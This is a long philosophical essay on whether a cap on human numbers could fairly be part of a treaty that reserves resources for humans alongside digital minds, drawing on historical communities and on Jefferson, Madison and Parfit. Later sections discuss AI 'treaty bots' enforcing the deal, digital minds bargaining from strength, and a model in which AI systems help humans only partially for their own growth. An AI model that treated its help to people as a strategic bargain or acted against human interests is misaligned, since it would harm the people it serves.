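The Hutterites limit the size of each colony without limiting births. A colony averages about 100 people. By the time it reaches 120 or 130, as few as 16 men may hold all the important posts for life, and the younger men have nothing to move up to. Families then start competing for positions for their sons, according to Peaceful Societies, a website about communities that avoid violence. The colony buys land, builds a second settlement and divides into two equal groups, which draw lots to decide who moves.

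Hutterite colonies usually establish a daughter colony about every fifteen years, according to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan. At that rate, one colony would become 1,024 within 150 years. Neighbours in Alberta blamed the Hutterites for the decline of family farms and persuaded the provincial government to stop land sales to them in 1942. According to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*, from 1947 a new colony could buy up to 6,400 acres if it was at least 60 kilometres from any existing one. Restrictions lasted until 1972. In effect, Alberta limited how much land the Hutterites could hold but let them decide how many children to have.

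Hutterite population growth has slowed. Figures in The Canadian Encyclopedia imply that the Hutterite population in Canada grew by about 1.5% a year between 2011 and 2016, compared with nearly 5% for a community that doubles every fifteen years. This is encouraging for a reserve that supports every child from common funds, because Hutterite colonies do the same and their members have still chosen smaller families. But even at 1.5% a year, a population doubles in less than fifty years, and a full reserve could buy more land only if digital minds sold some.

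### What Ostrom's principles leave open

Ostrom compared Törbel, the Japanese villages and other long-lasting commons with commons that had failed. She first looked for particular rules that the successful ones shared, and found none. She then settled on eight more general features, which she called design principles:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
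2. Rules about use fit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
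8. In large systems, small units belong to larger ones that handle the problems between them.

The principles have held up fairly well. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reports that 24 of 33 studies moderately or strongly supported them. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies and also found good support.

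Only the first principle is directly about membership, and it requires only that membership be clear. A closed membership list meets that requirement, but so does a rule that gives every newborn a share. None of the eight principles covers how rights should pass to children. Törbel's common rights passed to men who inherited land and stayed in the village, Japanese rights stayed with the household, and in eastern Spain the right to irrigation water usually went with a piece of land. None of these arrangements created a new full share at every birth. Ostrom also notes that the populations in her successful cases had been stable for long periods. Her principles are therefore good evidence about how people can manage a shared resource once the number of claims is under control, but much weaker evidence that people can control that number.

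Two of the principles also work better for limiting cattle than for limiting births. Törbel's herdsmen could count every cow as it went up the mountain, but checking for pregnancies would be as intrusive as China's records of menstrual cycles. A herder who has brought too many animals can pay a small fine and take the extra ones home, whereas a couple who pay a small fine for a third child still have a child who needs a share of resources for life.

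### The dispute over Rapa Nui

In *Collapse* (2005), the American writer Jared Diamond contrasted Tikopia with Rapa Nui (Easter Island). He argued that the people of Rapa Nui cut down their forests and outgrew their resources, and that famine and war then killed many of them before Europeans arrived.

Recent evidence is against that story. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota, Higham and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, analysed DNA from the remains of 15 islanders. They found no sign of a severe fall in population in the 1600s, which would have reduced genetic variety among later generations. According to Nature Asia, their results suggest a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the islanders. Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island's Ancient Population Never Faced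 Ecological Collapse, Suggests Another Study* reports that a separate 2024 study reached the same conclusion by using satellite images to map the islanders' rock gardens. It estimated that the gardens could have fed only about 4,000 people, so there may never have been a large population to collapse.

Rapa Nui is no longer a convincing example of what happens to a community that fails to limit its numbers, so it is weak support for a population cap. The islanders did lose nearly all their trees, and DNA might not reveal a brief or modest population decline. DNA also can't show whether they limited births.

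### Who bore the cost

Of these communities, only the Tikopians clearly connected the number of children with the amount of food on their island, and even they made most decisions family by family. Whether or not a community intended to limit its numbers, the people who suffered most were usually not the ones who made the decisions.

On Tikopia, men held all political power, and an eldest son normally controlled the family's land. Limiting the population harmed babies whose fathers rejected them, women who had dangerous abortions, and young men whose elders told them to stay single. In Törbel, only men voted. Women who were the first in their family to marry were about 26 on average, and those who were fifth or later were about 31. The difference was smaller among men, and Netting suggests that younger daughters stayed home to care for ageing parents. He also thinks that staying single in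 the parents' household was often an economically attractive choice. Until the twentieth century, a man who emigrated lost his rights in the common pasture and forest.

Modern contraception would remove the worst of these harms. A couple could marry at 20 instead of waiting ten years, and could stop at two children without infanticide. The members of a reserve could also give women and younger siblings an equal vote on any limit, which neither Törbel nor Tikopia did.

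The comparison fails instead because a Tikopian couple with many sons divided their own orchards among them, and a large family in Törbel divided its own meadows. This gave parents the reason for restraint that Hardin thought a shared fund would remove. The Hutterites shared their property and once had very large families, though they also had religious reasons for doing so. These few cases can't settle the matter, but they support a reserve of separate inheritances more than one that pays an equal dividend to every newborn.

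Size matters too, because ten billion people, nearly eight million times Tikopia's population, couldn't all know one another's families or rely on gossip and the authority of relatives, as the islanders did. Ostrom's eighth principle suggests dividing the reserve into many small communities, each with its own stock. Like separate endowments, this would protect each community from its neighbours' growth, as long as it kept their people out. Young adults in a fast-growing community would then be worse off than people born a few kilometres away and, unlike young people from Törbel and Tikopia, they couldn't leave.

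## Whether one generation may bind later ones to a limit

Young adults who cannot leave a crowded community might at least want to change its rules. Suppose that in 2100 ten billion humans sign a treaty with the digital minds, accepting a permanent limit of twenty billion humans in return for a guaranteed reserve of a trillion units of resources. If the population grows at 1% a year, it will reach the limit in about 2170. By then most of the signatories will be dead, and the limit will stop people who never voted on it from having children.

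### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic argument against such a commitment comes from *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Jefferson starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use the land and its produce while they live but have no power over it afterwards. If a man could commit his land to paying his debts forever, Jefferson argues, he could use up several generations' income in his own lifetime.

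Jefferson then worked out how long a decision may last. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. From it he calculated that, in a steady population, half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution naturally expires after that time.

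The length of Jefferson's term depends on how long people live. If everybody lived to 80, half of the adults in a steady population would die within about 30 years, and if everybody lived to 160, within about 70. If nobody died, the term would never end. *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (Bertram, 2004) describes the term slightly differently, as the time until most citizens live under laws they did not enact. The two versions agree for a steady population, but in a population without deaths that grew by 1% a year, newcomers would become the majority after about 70 years. A full reserve where nobody died would have no later generations to bind, because the limit would allow no births.

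Jefferson thought it was not enough that later people can repeal a law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can protect a law that most people oppose. Later humans couldn't even repeal the terms of the reserve on their own, since the digital minds are also a party to the treaty.

One of Jefferson's examples resembles the population treaty. In it, the French under Louis XV borrow from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", on condition that they pay no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year forever after. (That is what 5% interest becomes once 19 years of unpaid interest have been added to the loan.) He thought the next generation would owe nothing. The treaty's signatories would likewise enjoy the reserve at once and leave the limit to their descendants.

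### What later people inherit

Later people inherit benefits too. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and whoever enjoys the improvements takes on the obligations that come with them. A country may also borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed many generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison's test was that the debts the dead leave to the living must not exceed the benefits they leave them. He added that few of the burdens nations pass on would meet this test.

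The population treaty might easily meet this condition. If humans would otherwise have lost everything, the limit is like the debt from a war that prevented a conquest. But the limit gained humans nothing if the digital minds would have left them the same reserve anyway. People in 2300 may be unable to tell which is true.

Madison also feared that as laws neared their expiry date, property would lose value and people who wanted to keep the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. He preferred to assume that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Expiry is a more serious problem for a treaty than for a law. A parliament can pass a lapsed law again the next day, but if the whole treaty lapsed, humans would have to bargain for their reserve again, perhaps with a much stronger opponent.

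### Constitutions, debts and treaties

| Commitment | How later people can end it | What ending it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | amend it, often by a large majority | political conflict |
| Public debt | repay it, or default | dearer loans |
| Treaty | get the other party's consent, use an exit clause, or prove narrow legal grounds | whatever the treaty secured |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one of those grounds is a fundamental change of circumstances. A country that relies on it must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms their remaining obligations.

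Hungary argued that changed circumstances allowed it to end a treaty in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, decided in 1997. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, citing political upheaval, lower expected profits and new environmental knowledge. The court decided by eleven votes to four that the notice had not ended the treaty. It held that the changes did not radically transform Hungary's obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. The treaty also contained clauses for adapting the project, and the court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, to negotiate in good faith.

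Later humans would have a weak case under this rule, because the drafters of a treaty that limits population would have foreseen population growth. An end to ageing might qualify if the drafters had not considered it. The Convention also forbids countries to use the argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, and a treaty that reserved the Solar System for humans would probably count as one. This exception would also protect humans, since the digital minds couldn't cite changed circumstances to move the border.

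### People who exist because of the limit

Suppose a woman born in 2300 wants a third child. She probably owes her existence to the signatories who accepted the limit, which is a problem for any complaint that they harmed her by accepting it.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argues that if our parents had conceived a child a few months later, that child would have been somebody else. The limit changes how many children couples have and when, so it also changes who is born and who later meets and has children. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it.

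Parfit illustrated the problem with a community that decides to deplete its resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that people are slightly better off for two centuries, after which their successors are much worse off. But those successors would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources. *Persons in Prospect* imagines them commuting on foot and reading by candlelight, and having to admit that nobody could have saved the resources for them. So if an act can be wrong only by making somebody worse off, it's hard to explain how the signatories wronged Ana, as long as her life is worth living.

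But this does not excuse everything done under the treaty. A girl who was five in 2100 would have existed without it, so the limit may well have harmed her. Ana, too, already exists by the time she wants a third child, so officials who fine her when they could waive the fine make her worse off. The non-identity problem answers her complaint against the dead signatories, but not her complaint against whoever enforces the limit.

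Some philosophers say that the signatories could violate Ana's rights without making her worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man pays them to let him keep the child as a slave. The child may be glad to be alive and would not otherwise exist, but the contract clearly doesn't bind the child. Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, since people who are glad to be alive might waive them. Still, Ana can be glad that she was born without waiving her right to refuse sterilisation. A treaty that allowed forced sterilisation would violate that right however old it was. She has a weaker complaint against a treaty that only fixes the size of the reserve, because her right to found a family doesn't clearly include a right to extra resources.

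Ana could also object that the treaty divided its burdens unfairly between generations. Suppose the signatories exempted themselves, had as many children as they liked, and limited every later couple to one child until the population fell again. Different people would be born as a result, and the exemption might harm none of them. But the signatories would have kept a freedom for themselves and made everyone else bear the burden. This objection seems sound to me, though it needs some standard of fair terms.

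### Choosing in ignorance of one's generation

Rawls's theory of just savings suggests such a standard, namely the limit people would accept if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. They would reject the exemption because they would probably belong to a later generation. They would also have good reason to want some limit, since without one population growth would keep shrinking their shares. With a limit of twenty billion people, an equal share would never fall below 50 units.

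The method is biased, however, because the people choosing know that they will exist. They lose nothing when others are never born, so they might prefer a limit of one billion people with 1,000 units each. Their only reasons to choose a higher limit are that they may want large families and that a small population carries risks.

They would also be wary of a permanent limit. In their century, fertility might be so low that the limit was pointless, or technology might have made 10 units as useful as 50. Suppose the digital minds offered a trillion units for a permanent limit, or 900 billion for one that later humans could revise. With twenty billion people, each would have 50 units under the first treaty and 45 under the second. If a decent life takes 40 units, giving up 5 for the power to correct a mistake seems sensible.

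Even if Ana would have agreed to the treaty under these conditions, she never did. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, reports the objection that in arguments of this kind the justification comes entirely from the fairness of the terms, and the imagined consent adds little. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* calls it "strictly impossible" to get the consent of people who don't live at the same time, so nobody could have asked Ana in advance. The thought experiment can therefore help drafters write a reasonable limit, but it doesn't create a promise that Ana has to keep.

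### Consent by staying

Otsuka, the left-libertarian who would give every generation an equally good share of natural resources, asks for actual consent. He thinks people can give it by continuing to live in a society, but only if they are really free to leave. Agmon lists Otsuka's conditions: resources must be distributed equally enough for everyone to afford to move, there must be many different societies to choose from, and a body above them must settle boundaries and disputes. Otsuka would even let someone secede with a plot of land and form a society of one.

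Nobody on a full reserve could leave it if digital minds owned everything outside, but people might be able to move within it. Under a share cap, Ana could take her 50 units to a community with no birth limit and divide them among six children. Moving wouldn't help her under a headcount cap, because her children would count towards the twenty billion wherever she lived. Otsuka's view therefore favours a limit on shares over a limit on numbers.

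A review of Otsuka's *Libertarianism without Inequality*, published under the same title, points out that he exempts the body above the societies from the need for consent because there would be chaos without that body. Someone could defend a cap on population in the same way, but they would have to show that limiting shares was not enough to prevent the chaos.

Until societies meet his conditions, Otsuka thinks Jefferson's renewal votes would improve democracies. Agmon objects that many people would still have no say, either because they lose the vote or because they reach voting age just after it. The delay matters a lot for a birth limit, since a woman who turned 18 a year after one vote would be 36 at the next. Voting every five years would shorten her wait to four years, but it could make long-term planning harder. Otsuka is less worried about instability, because Britain and Israel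 can change their basic laws by a simple majority and rarely make major changes.

Agmon's argument is only about consent, and he allows that there may be other reasons to hold such votes. One good reason is to correct mistakes, since population forecasts have often been badly wrong.

### Treaty bots

Humans who live beside AI also have a strong reason to want a permanent treaty. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, nobody could expect to survive all those in a normal human lifetime. If a society of digital minds ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one revolution per century of its own time, humans would live through one every five weeks. Treaty bots, the AI enforcers they propose, could keep the reserve safe throughout. Exact copies of the original bots could replace any that failed,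 so their commitment need not weaken.

The same bots would stop people from escaping a bad agreement in the usual ways, which are to repeal the rule, stop enforcing it, find a judge who interprets it generously or, in the worst case, revolt. China's leaders could end the one-child policy after 35 years because they still controlled the officials who enforced it. A bot built in 1980 to enforce that policy forever would still be punishing couples for having a second child, even though China's population is now shrinking.

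Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. One way to follow that advice is to have the bot enforce a procedure for setting the limit. It would guard the reserve, count the population, let the living vote on the limit, and carry out the result.

Humans would still have to trust the bot. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable party could design it and the more capable party inspect it, which would make it harder for the more capable party to hide a flaw. This arrangement fails if humans can't design a capable enough bot. Counting votes should be easier than judging whether an old bargain is still fair, but the bot would also have to resist attack by minds far more capable than its designers.

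### Clauses that let a limit change

The drafters could choose between several ways of keeping the limit open to revision.

| Clause | If nobody acts | Who can change the limit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | the limit ends on a set date | both sides together can extend it | people may need a limit and fail to agree on a new one |
| Periodic renewal | the limit ends unless humans vote to keep it | human voters | digital minds cannot rely on it |
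| Right to renegotiate | the limit continues | both sides together | the stronger side can refuse |
| Exit after notice | the limit continues | either side can end the whole treaty | humans may lose the reserve |

Drafters should define these terms, because a "sunset clause" can also make obligations last longer. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* concerns an energy treaty clause that protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. A similar clause in a treaty with digital minds would benefit humans by protecting the reserve for a time if the digital minds withdrew.

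Nobody knows what digital minds would accept, but how much they stand to lose gives some indication. Suppose the limit lapses when there are twenty billion people with 50 units each, and the population then grows at 1% a year for twenty years, to 24.4 billion. If the reserve is a fixed total, each person's share falls to 41 units and the digital minds give up nothing more. If they have guaranteed 50 units for each person, they must provide another 220 billion units. They could therefore let humans vote on a limit without losing resources if the total were fixed, but would be less willing to do so if they had guaranteed an amount per person with no ceiling on the total.

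Digital minds might also worry that a lapse in the limit would be hard to undo. Voters could restore the limit after twenty years, but the extra 4.4 billion people would already be alive, with claims to food and shelter. If shares then fell below 40, people could demand help from digital minds even though the treaty fixed the total. Digital minds might therefore ask for several years' notice before a limit ended, but this would again make some people wait through the years when they could have children.

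Jefferson's argument also applies to digital minds, so humans should be careful about using it. If the number of digital minds doubled every year, half of those existing a year after the signing would not have existed when the agreement was signed. If later humans may drop the limit because they never agreed to it, new digital minds could claim the same right to drop the reserve. An exact copy of a signatory might remember making the promise, and so have a better reason to keep it than a human signatory's grandchild would, though a newly designed mind would have no such memory.

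Madison's principle gives both sides a better answer. New digital minds that take over resources held under the treaty also take on the duty to leave the reserve alone, and humans who keep the reserve accept reasonable conditions on it, such as a promise to make no further claims on outside resources. A permanent rule about how many children Ana may have goes much further, because it governs her family as well as the property she inherits.

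Even a fixed reserve could become too small, so the treaty could require new talks if shares fell below 45 units. The digital minds might refuse to agree to anything, and Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI will help parties reach agreements than that it will help enforce them, so the treaty could name a default in advance. If talks failed for five years, the bot might release a further 100 billion units, once only, and humans would have to decide how to live within the new total. Digital minds would know the most they could lose, and people born after the signing would have some protection against a mistake they had no part in.

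## Whether a population cap could be a fair condition of living with AI

Digital minds could have a respectable reason for asking humans to limit their numbers, provided they limited their own as well. The best argument for such a treaty runs like this:

1. The resources that humans and digital minds can reach are finite.
2. The treaty guarantees each side a share of them.
3. Neither side may enlarge its claim by multiplying.
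4. So each side must either limit its numbers or accept a fixed total, however many members it comes to have.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and humans need that premise more than digital minds do. If births could enlarge the human share of resources, copying could enlarge the digital share much faster.

The conclusion leaves each side a choice, and a side that accepts a fixed total of resources doesn't also need a population cap. Defenders of a cap therefore have to argue that the total won't stay fixed, because once too many people share it, somebody will have to rescue them, and the rescue will increase their claim on resources.

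### The garden-waste test

Shulman and Bostrom test whether limits on digital minds would be discriminatory by asking whether people would accept the same limits on humans in similar circumstances. They imagine a reactor that turns garden waste into babies. Someone whose reactor made a baby every five minutes would have about 105,000 children a year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that societies might require bonds from would-be parents or ration birth permits. If those rules would be acceptable for humans with reactors, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds, because the reason for the rules is how fast the parents can reproduce, regardless of what they are made of.

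The test also works in reverse. If digital minds needed nine months to make a copy and eighteen years to raise it, and their numbers seemed likely to peak and then fall, hardly anyone would demand a cap on them. Humans today are in much the same position, so the test doesn't support capping the human population now.

A slow-growing population can still fill its reserve eventually, and then the reason for limiting the reactors would apply to it too. An even-handed rule might bar both sides from creating members they can't provide for. Given the same room to grow, a human population growing by 1% a year would take about seventy times as long to reach this limit as a digital population that doubled every year. Bostrom and Shulman accept that digital minds may need different rules about reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds, because digital minds are so easy to copy. They compare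 this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations.

Limits on copying are also easier to enforce decently than limits on births. Caviola and Saad mention that governments could limit how fast anyone produces digital minds, or require monitoring. An inspector could enforce such rules at a data centre before a new mind existed, without intruding on anyone's body.

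### What both sides would have to limit

A cap on humans alone would not be reciprocal. Each side could have its own cap, but digital minds may not have a definite headcount. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle be a person without having any feelings, if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. Such a person could split into many duplicates and merge them again, so there may be no clear answer to how many persons it is. Under a cap of a trillion, digital minds could merge into a trillion much larger minds and use more energy than before.

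The treaty could limit digital minds' energy or computing power instead, but that would be a share cap. They could then have as many offspring as they liked within their share, while humans would need permission for each birth. If both sides must accept the same kind of limit, humans should have a share cap too.

Even if humans and digital minds faced the same kind of limit, it would be harder on humans. Digital minds could increase their number on a fixed energy supply by running each one more slowly, but each human body needs roughly 100 watts. Humans could reasonably ask for a larger initial share to make up for this.

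### Permission to marry in Bohemia

The Habsburg rulers of Bohemia and Moravia, in what is now the Czech Republic, once made a population cap a condition of letting Jews stay. Maria Theresa ordered their expulsion in the 1740s, and according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's entry *Familianten Gesetz*, she revoked the order on condition that their number did not increase. A 1787 census counted 8,541 Jewish families in Bohemia, and the government allowed 8,600.

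The main measure was a law of 1726 that let only one son in each Jewish family marry. Kral (2019), in *Der Einfluss des habsburgischen Familiantengesetzes auf das generative Verhalten der Juden*, explains that the authorities wanted to have as few Jews as possible and to collect as much tax as possible from them. After 1752 the richest families could get permits for second sons and occasionally third sons, while eldest sons who couldn't raise the minimum capital lost their places. Many couples married without permission, and official registers listed the wives as single mothers. The law lasted until 1849, and in that time Bohemia's Jewish population at least doubled and gradually became poorer.

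In 1823, the local lord's administration in the town of Polna tried to charge Jewish residents a new protection fee. When higher authorities blocked the fee, the administration began giving marriage places only to men who signed a promise to pay it. One resident, Elias Basch, waited four years for a place that then went to somebody else. In 1834 he applied for another on the day its childless holder died, explaining that he didn't want a rival to get in first.

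A treaty with digital minds could have a better purpose than the Habsburg law, and it could bind both sides. But the officials in Polna found that people will agree to almost anything for permission to start a family, and whoever issued permits under a population cap could find the same.

### Agreement without an alternative

Humans could vote for a cap and still not have accepted it freely. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that a poor labourer consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Humans who would starve without the treaty would be in a similar position, as would descendants born under it who couldn't leave.

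Defenders of a cap can reply that desperate people sometimes get fair terms. A captain who pulls a drowning man out of the water may make him follow the ship's safety rules, but may not demand his house. This reply is good, but it depends on the terms being reasonable, and the man's agreement adds very little. A cap would also have to be justified by reasonable terms, whatever the result of the vote.

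Bargaining power can't show that the terms are reasonable. Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources according to it comes "perilously close" to treating might as right. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls assumed people were roughly equal in power and needed one another's cooperation. Both assumptions may be false for humans and AI persons, who might gain nothing from offering humans a fair deal. Humans would then have to argue that persons have claims on each other no matter how weak they are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend AI persons on similar grounds, by basing their standing on their moral capacities.

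Digital minds' agreement might not show that a cap is fair either, because their designers could have built them to favour human interests. Bostrom and Shulman say that even informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

Guaranteeing the reserve first and negotiating the cap separately would make human consent more meaningful. If humans kept their trillion units whatever they decided, and digital minds offered another 200 billion in return for a cap, humans could refuse and still have enough to live on.

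Enforcing a headcount cap would also be more intrusive than enforcing a cap on humanity's share of resources. To enforce an exact headcount cap, digital minds would have to know who was pregnant and prevent births, or threaten a human government until it did this for them. A share cap would require only metering the energy and materials that humans take, which a treaty bot could do without knowing anything about anyone's family. If digital minds only want to keep their own resources, a share cap is enough.

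### Whether fewer humans would be weaker

A cap might also leave humans with less influence over AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how this could happen. AI systems that share code and hardware can fail together, and people may then choose which ones to repair. Helping humans leaves a system with fewer resources for copying itself but makes it more likely to be repaired after a failure. It therefore works like insurance, and a family of AI systems may grow fastest in the long run if only some of its members help.

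In the version where humans offer only repairs, the share of helpful systems that grows fastest is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a common failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. Humans repair a helpful system with probability *s*, which must be above one half, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Humans' capacity to restore failed systems is *h*<sub>H</sub>, and the AI systems' own capacity is *h*<sub>A</sub>. If a larger human population has a greater capacity for repairs, the last term shrinks and more systems help.

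In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, *p* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2, *s* is 0.98 and *h*<sub>A</sub> is 0.5, and human repair capacity equals the size of the human population in the model's units. The formula gives a helpful share of 1% for a human population of 1, 25% for 2, 33% for 3 and 43% for 10. As AI becomes very numerous, humans need a share of about 32% to keep growing, so a cap of 2 would eventually lead to human extinction but a cap of 3 would not. Even without a cap, humans reached the necessary share within ten generations in only 52% of 1,000 runs. When AI systems had few early failures, they multiplied faster, and humans could begin to decline before enough systems were helping them.

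More humans make AI systems more helpful only under certain conditions:

- A larger population must be able to do more repairs. Extra people who live on the reserve's income and know nothing about computers may add no capacity at all.
- One repair must serve every system that needs it, as a software patch does. If humans have to fix each system separately, growth in the number of AI systems spreads their help more thinly.
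- People must be able to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones. Suppose the population doubles from 3 to 6, and the newcomers repair systems at random. Average accuracy falls from 98% to 74%, and the helpful share drops from 33% to zero.
- AI systems must be able to restore themselves to some extent, but not too well. If they can't do it at all, the size of the human population makes no difference to the helpful share. If their capacity is more than about 56% of humans' in this example, no system helps, however accurately humans choose.

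Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume, without explaining how, that unhelpful AI systems reduce human population growth. Their model still gives a reason to be wary of a low cap while AI depends on human technicians, power stations and chip factories. A long fall in birth rates could do the same damage. The model offers much less support for a growing population once machines do all the work, because extra people would then contribute hardly any repairs. Humans might gain more by training people to evaluate AI systems and keeping control of some of the hardware.

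### When the reserve is overgrown

A share cap is hardest to defend when there are too many people for the reserve to support. Suppose humans have a reserve of a trillion units, or 0.01% of all resources, and each person needs 20 for food, shelter and medical care. The reserve can support 50 billion people. After about ten years of 1% annual growth, there are 55 billion people with 18.2 units each, and children are going hungry while digital minds hold the other 9,999 trillion units.

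Bringing everyone back up to 20 would take 100 billion units, about 0.001% of what the digital minds have. The children had no say in the treaty or in being born, though the digital minds could say that the treaty fixed the total and that humans chose to have them. By O'Neill's lifeboat argument, keeping food from the children by force would be killing them. Leaving parents alone is not enough to make a treaty fair if it requires this killing.

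If large families divided their inheritance so many times that children went hungry before the reserve was full, other humans should feed those children before asking outsiders for anything.

Once the whole reserve is too small, four policies would have different results. The assumption behind the figures is that a fifth of the extra births would still happen under the cap, and half under fees.

| Policy | People | Units each, before any rescue | Units needed from outside | Main cost |
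|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount cap of 50 billion | 51 billion | 19.6 | 20 billion | pressure or force to prevent births |
| Share cap alone | 55 billion | 18.2 | 100 billion | hunger if no help comes |
| Fees for additional children | 52.5 billion | 19.0 | 50 billion | fewer children for poorer couples |
| Share cap with renegotiation | 55 billion | 18.2 | 100 billion | digital minds pay for human growth |

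The cap produces the smallest shortage, but it doesn't remove the need for a rescue. Fees would have to begin long before the reserve was full, while couples could still afford them.

Renegotiation feeds everybody, but digital minds would have to provide more as the population grew. If it kept growing by 1% a year and they kept everyone at 20 units, the extra resources they provided would reach 1% of their holdings after about 450 years, 10% after nearly 700, and all of them after a little over 900. Defenders of a cap are therefore right that open-ended rescue can't last. But digital minds would have centuries to find another solution, so they couldn't claim an emergency when they had to provide the first 100 billion units.

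Digital minds also could not fairly make that first transfer depend on a population cap. If humans refused the cap, digital minds could carry out their threat only by letting children starve. They could instead limit their aid to 20 units a person, which would keep every child fed and still give people a reason to have smaller families.

A cap would be easier to justify if feeding another human meant leaving an existing digital mind without the energy to run. Both sides would then have to stop growing, and digital minds would have to stop copying themselves before they asked humans to have fewer children.
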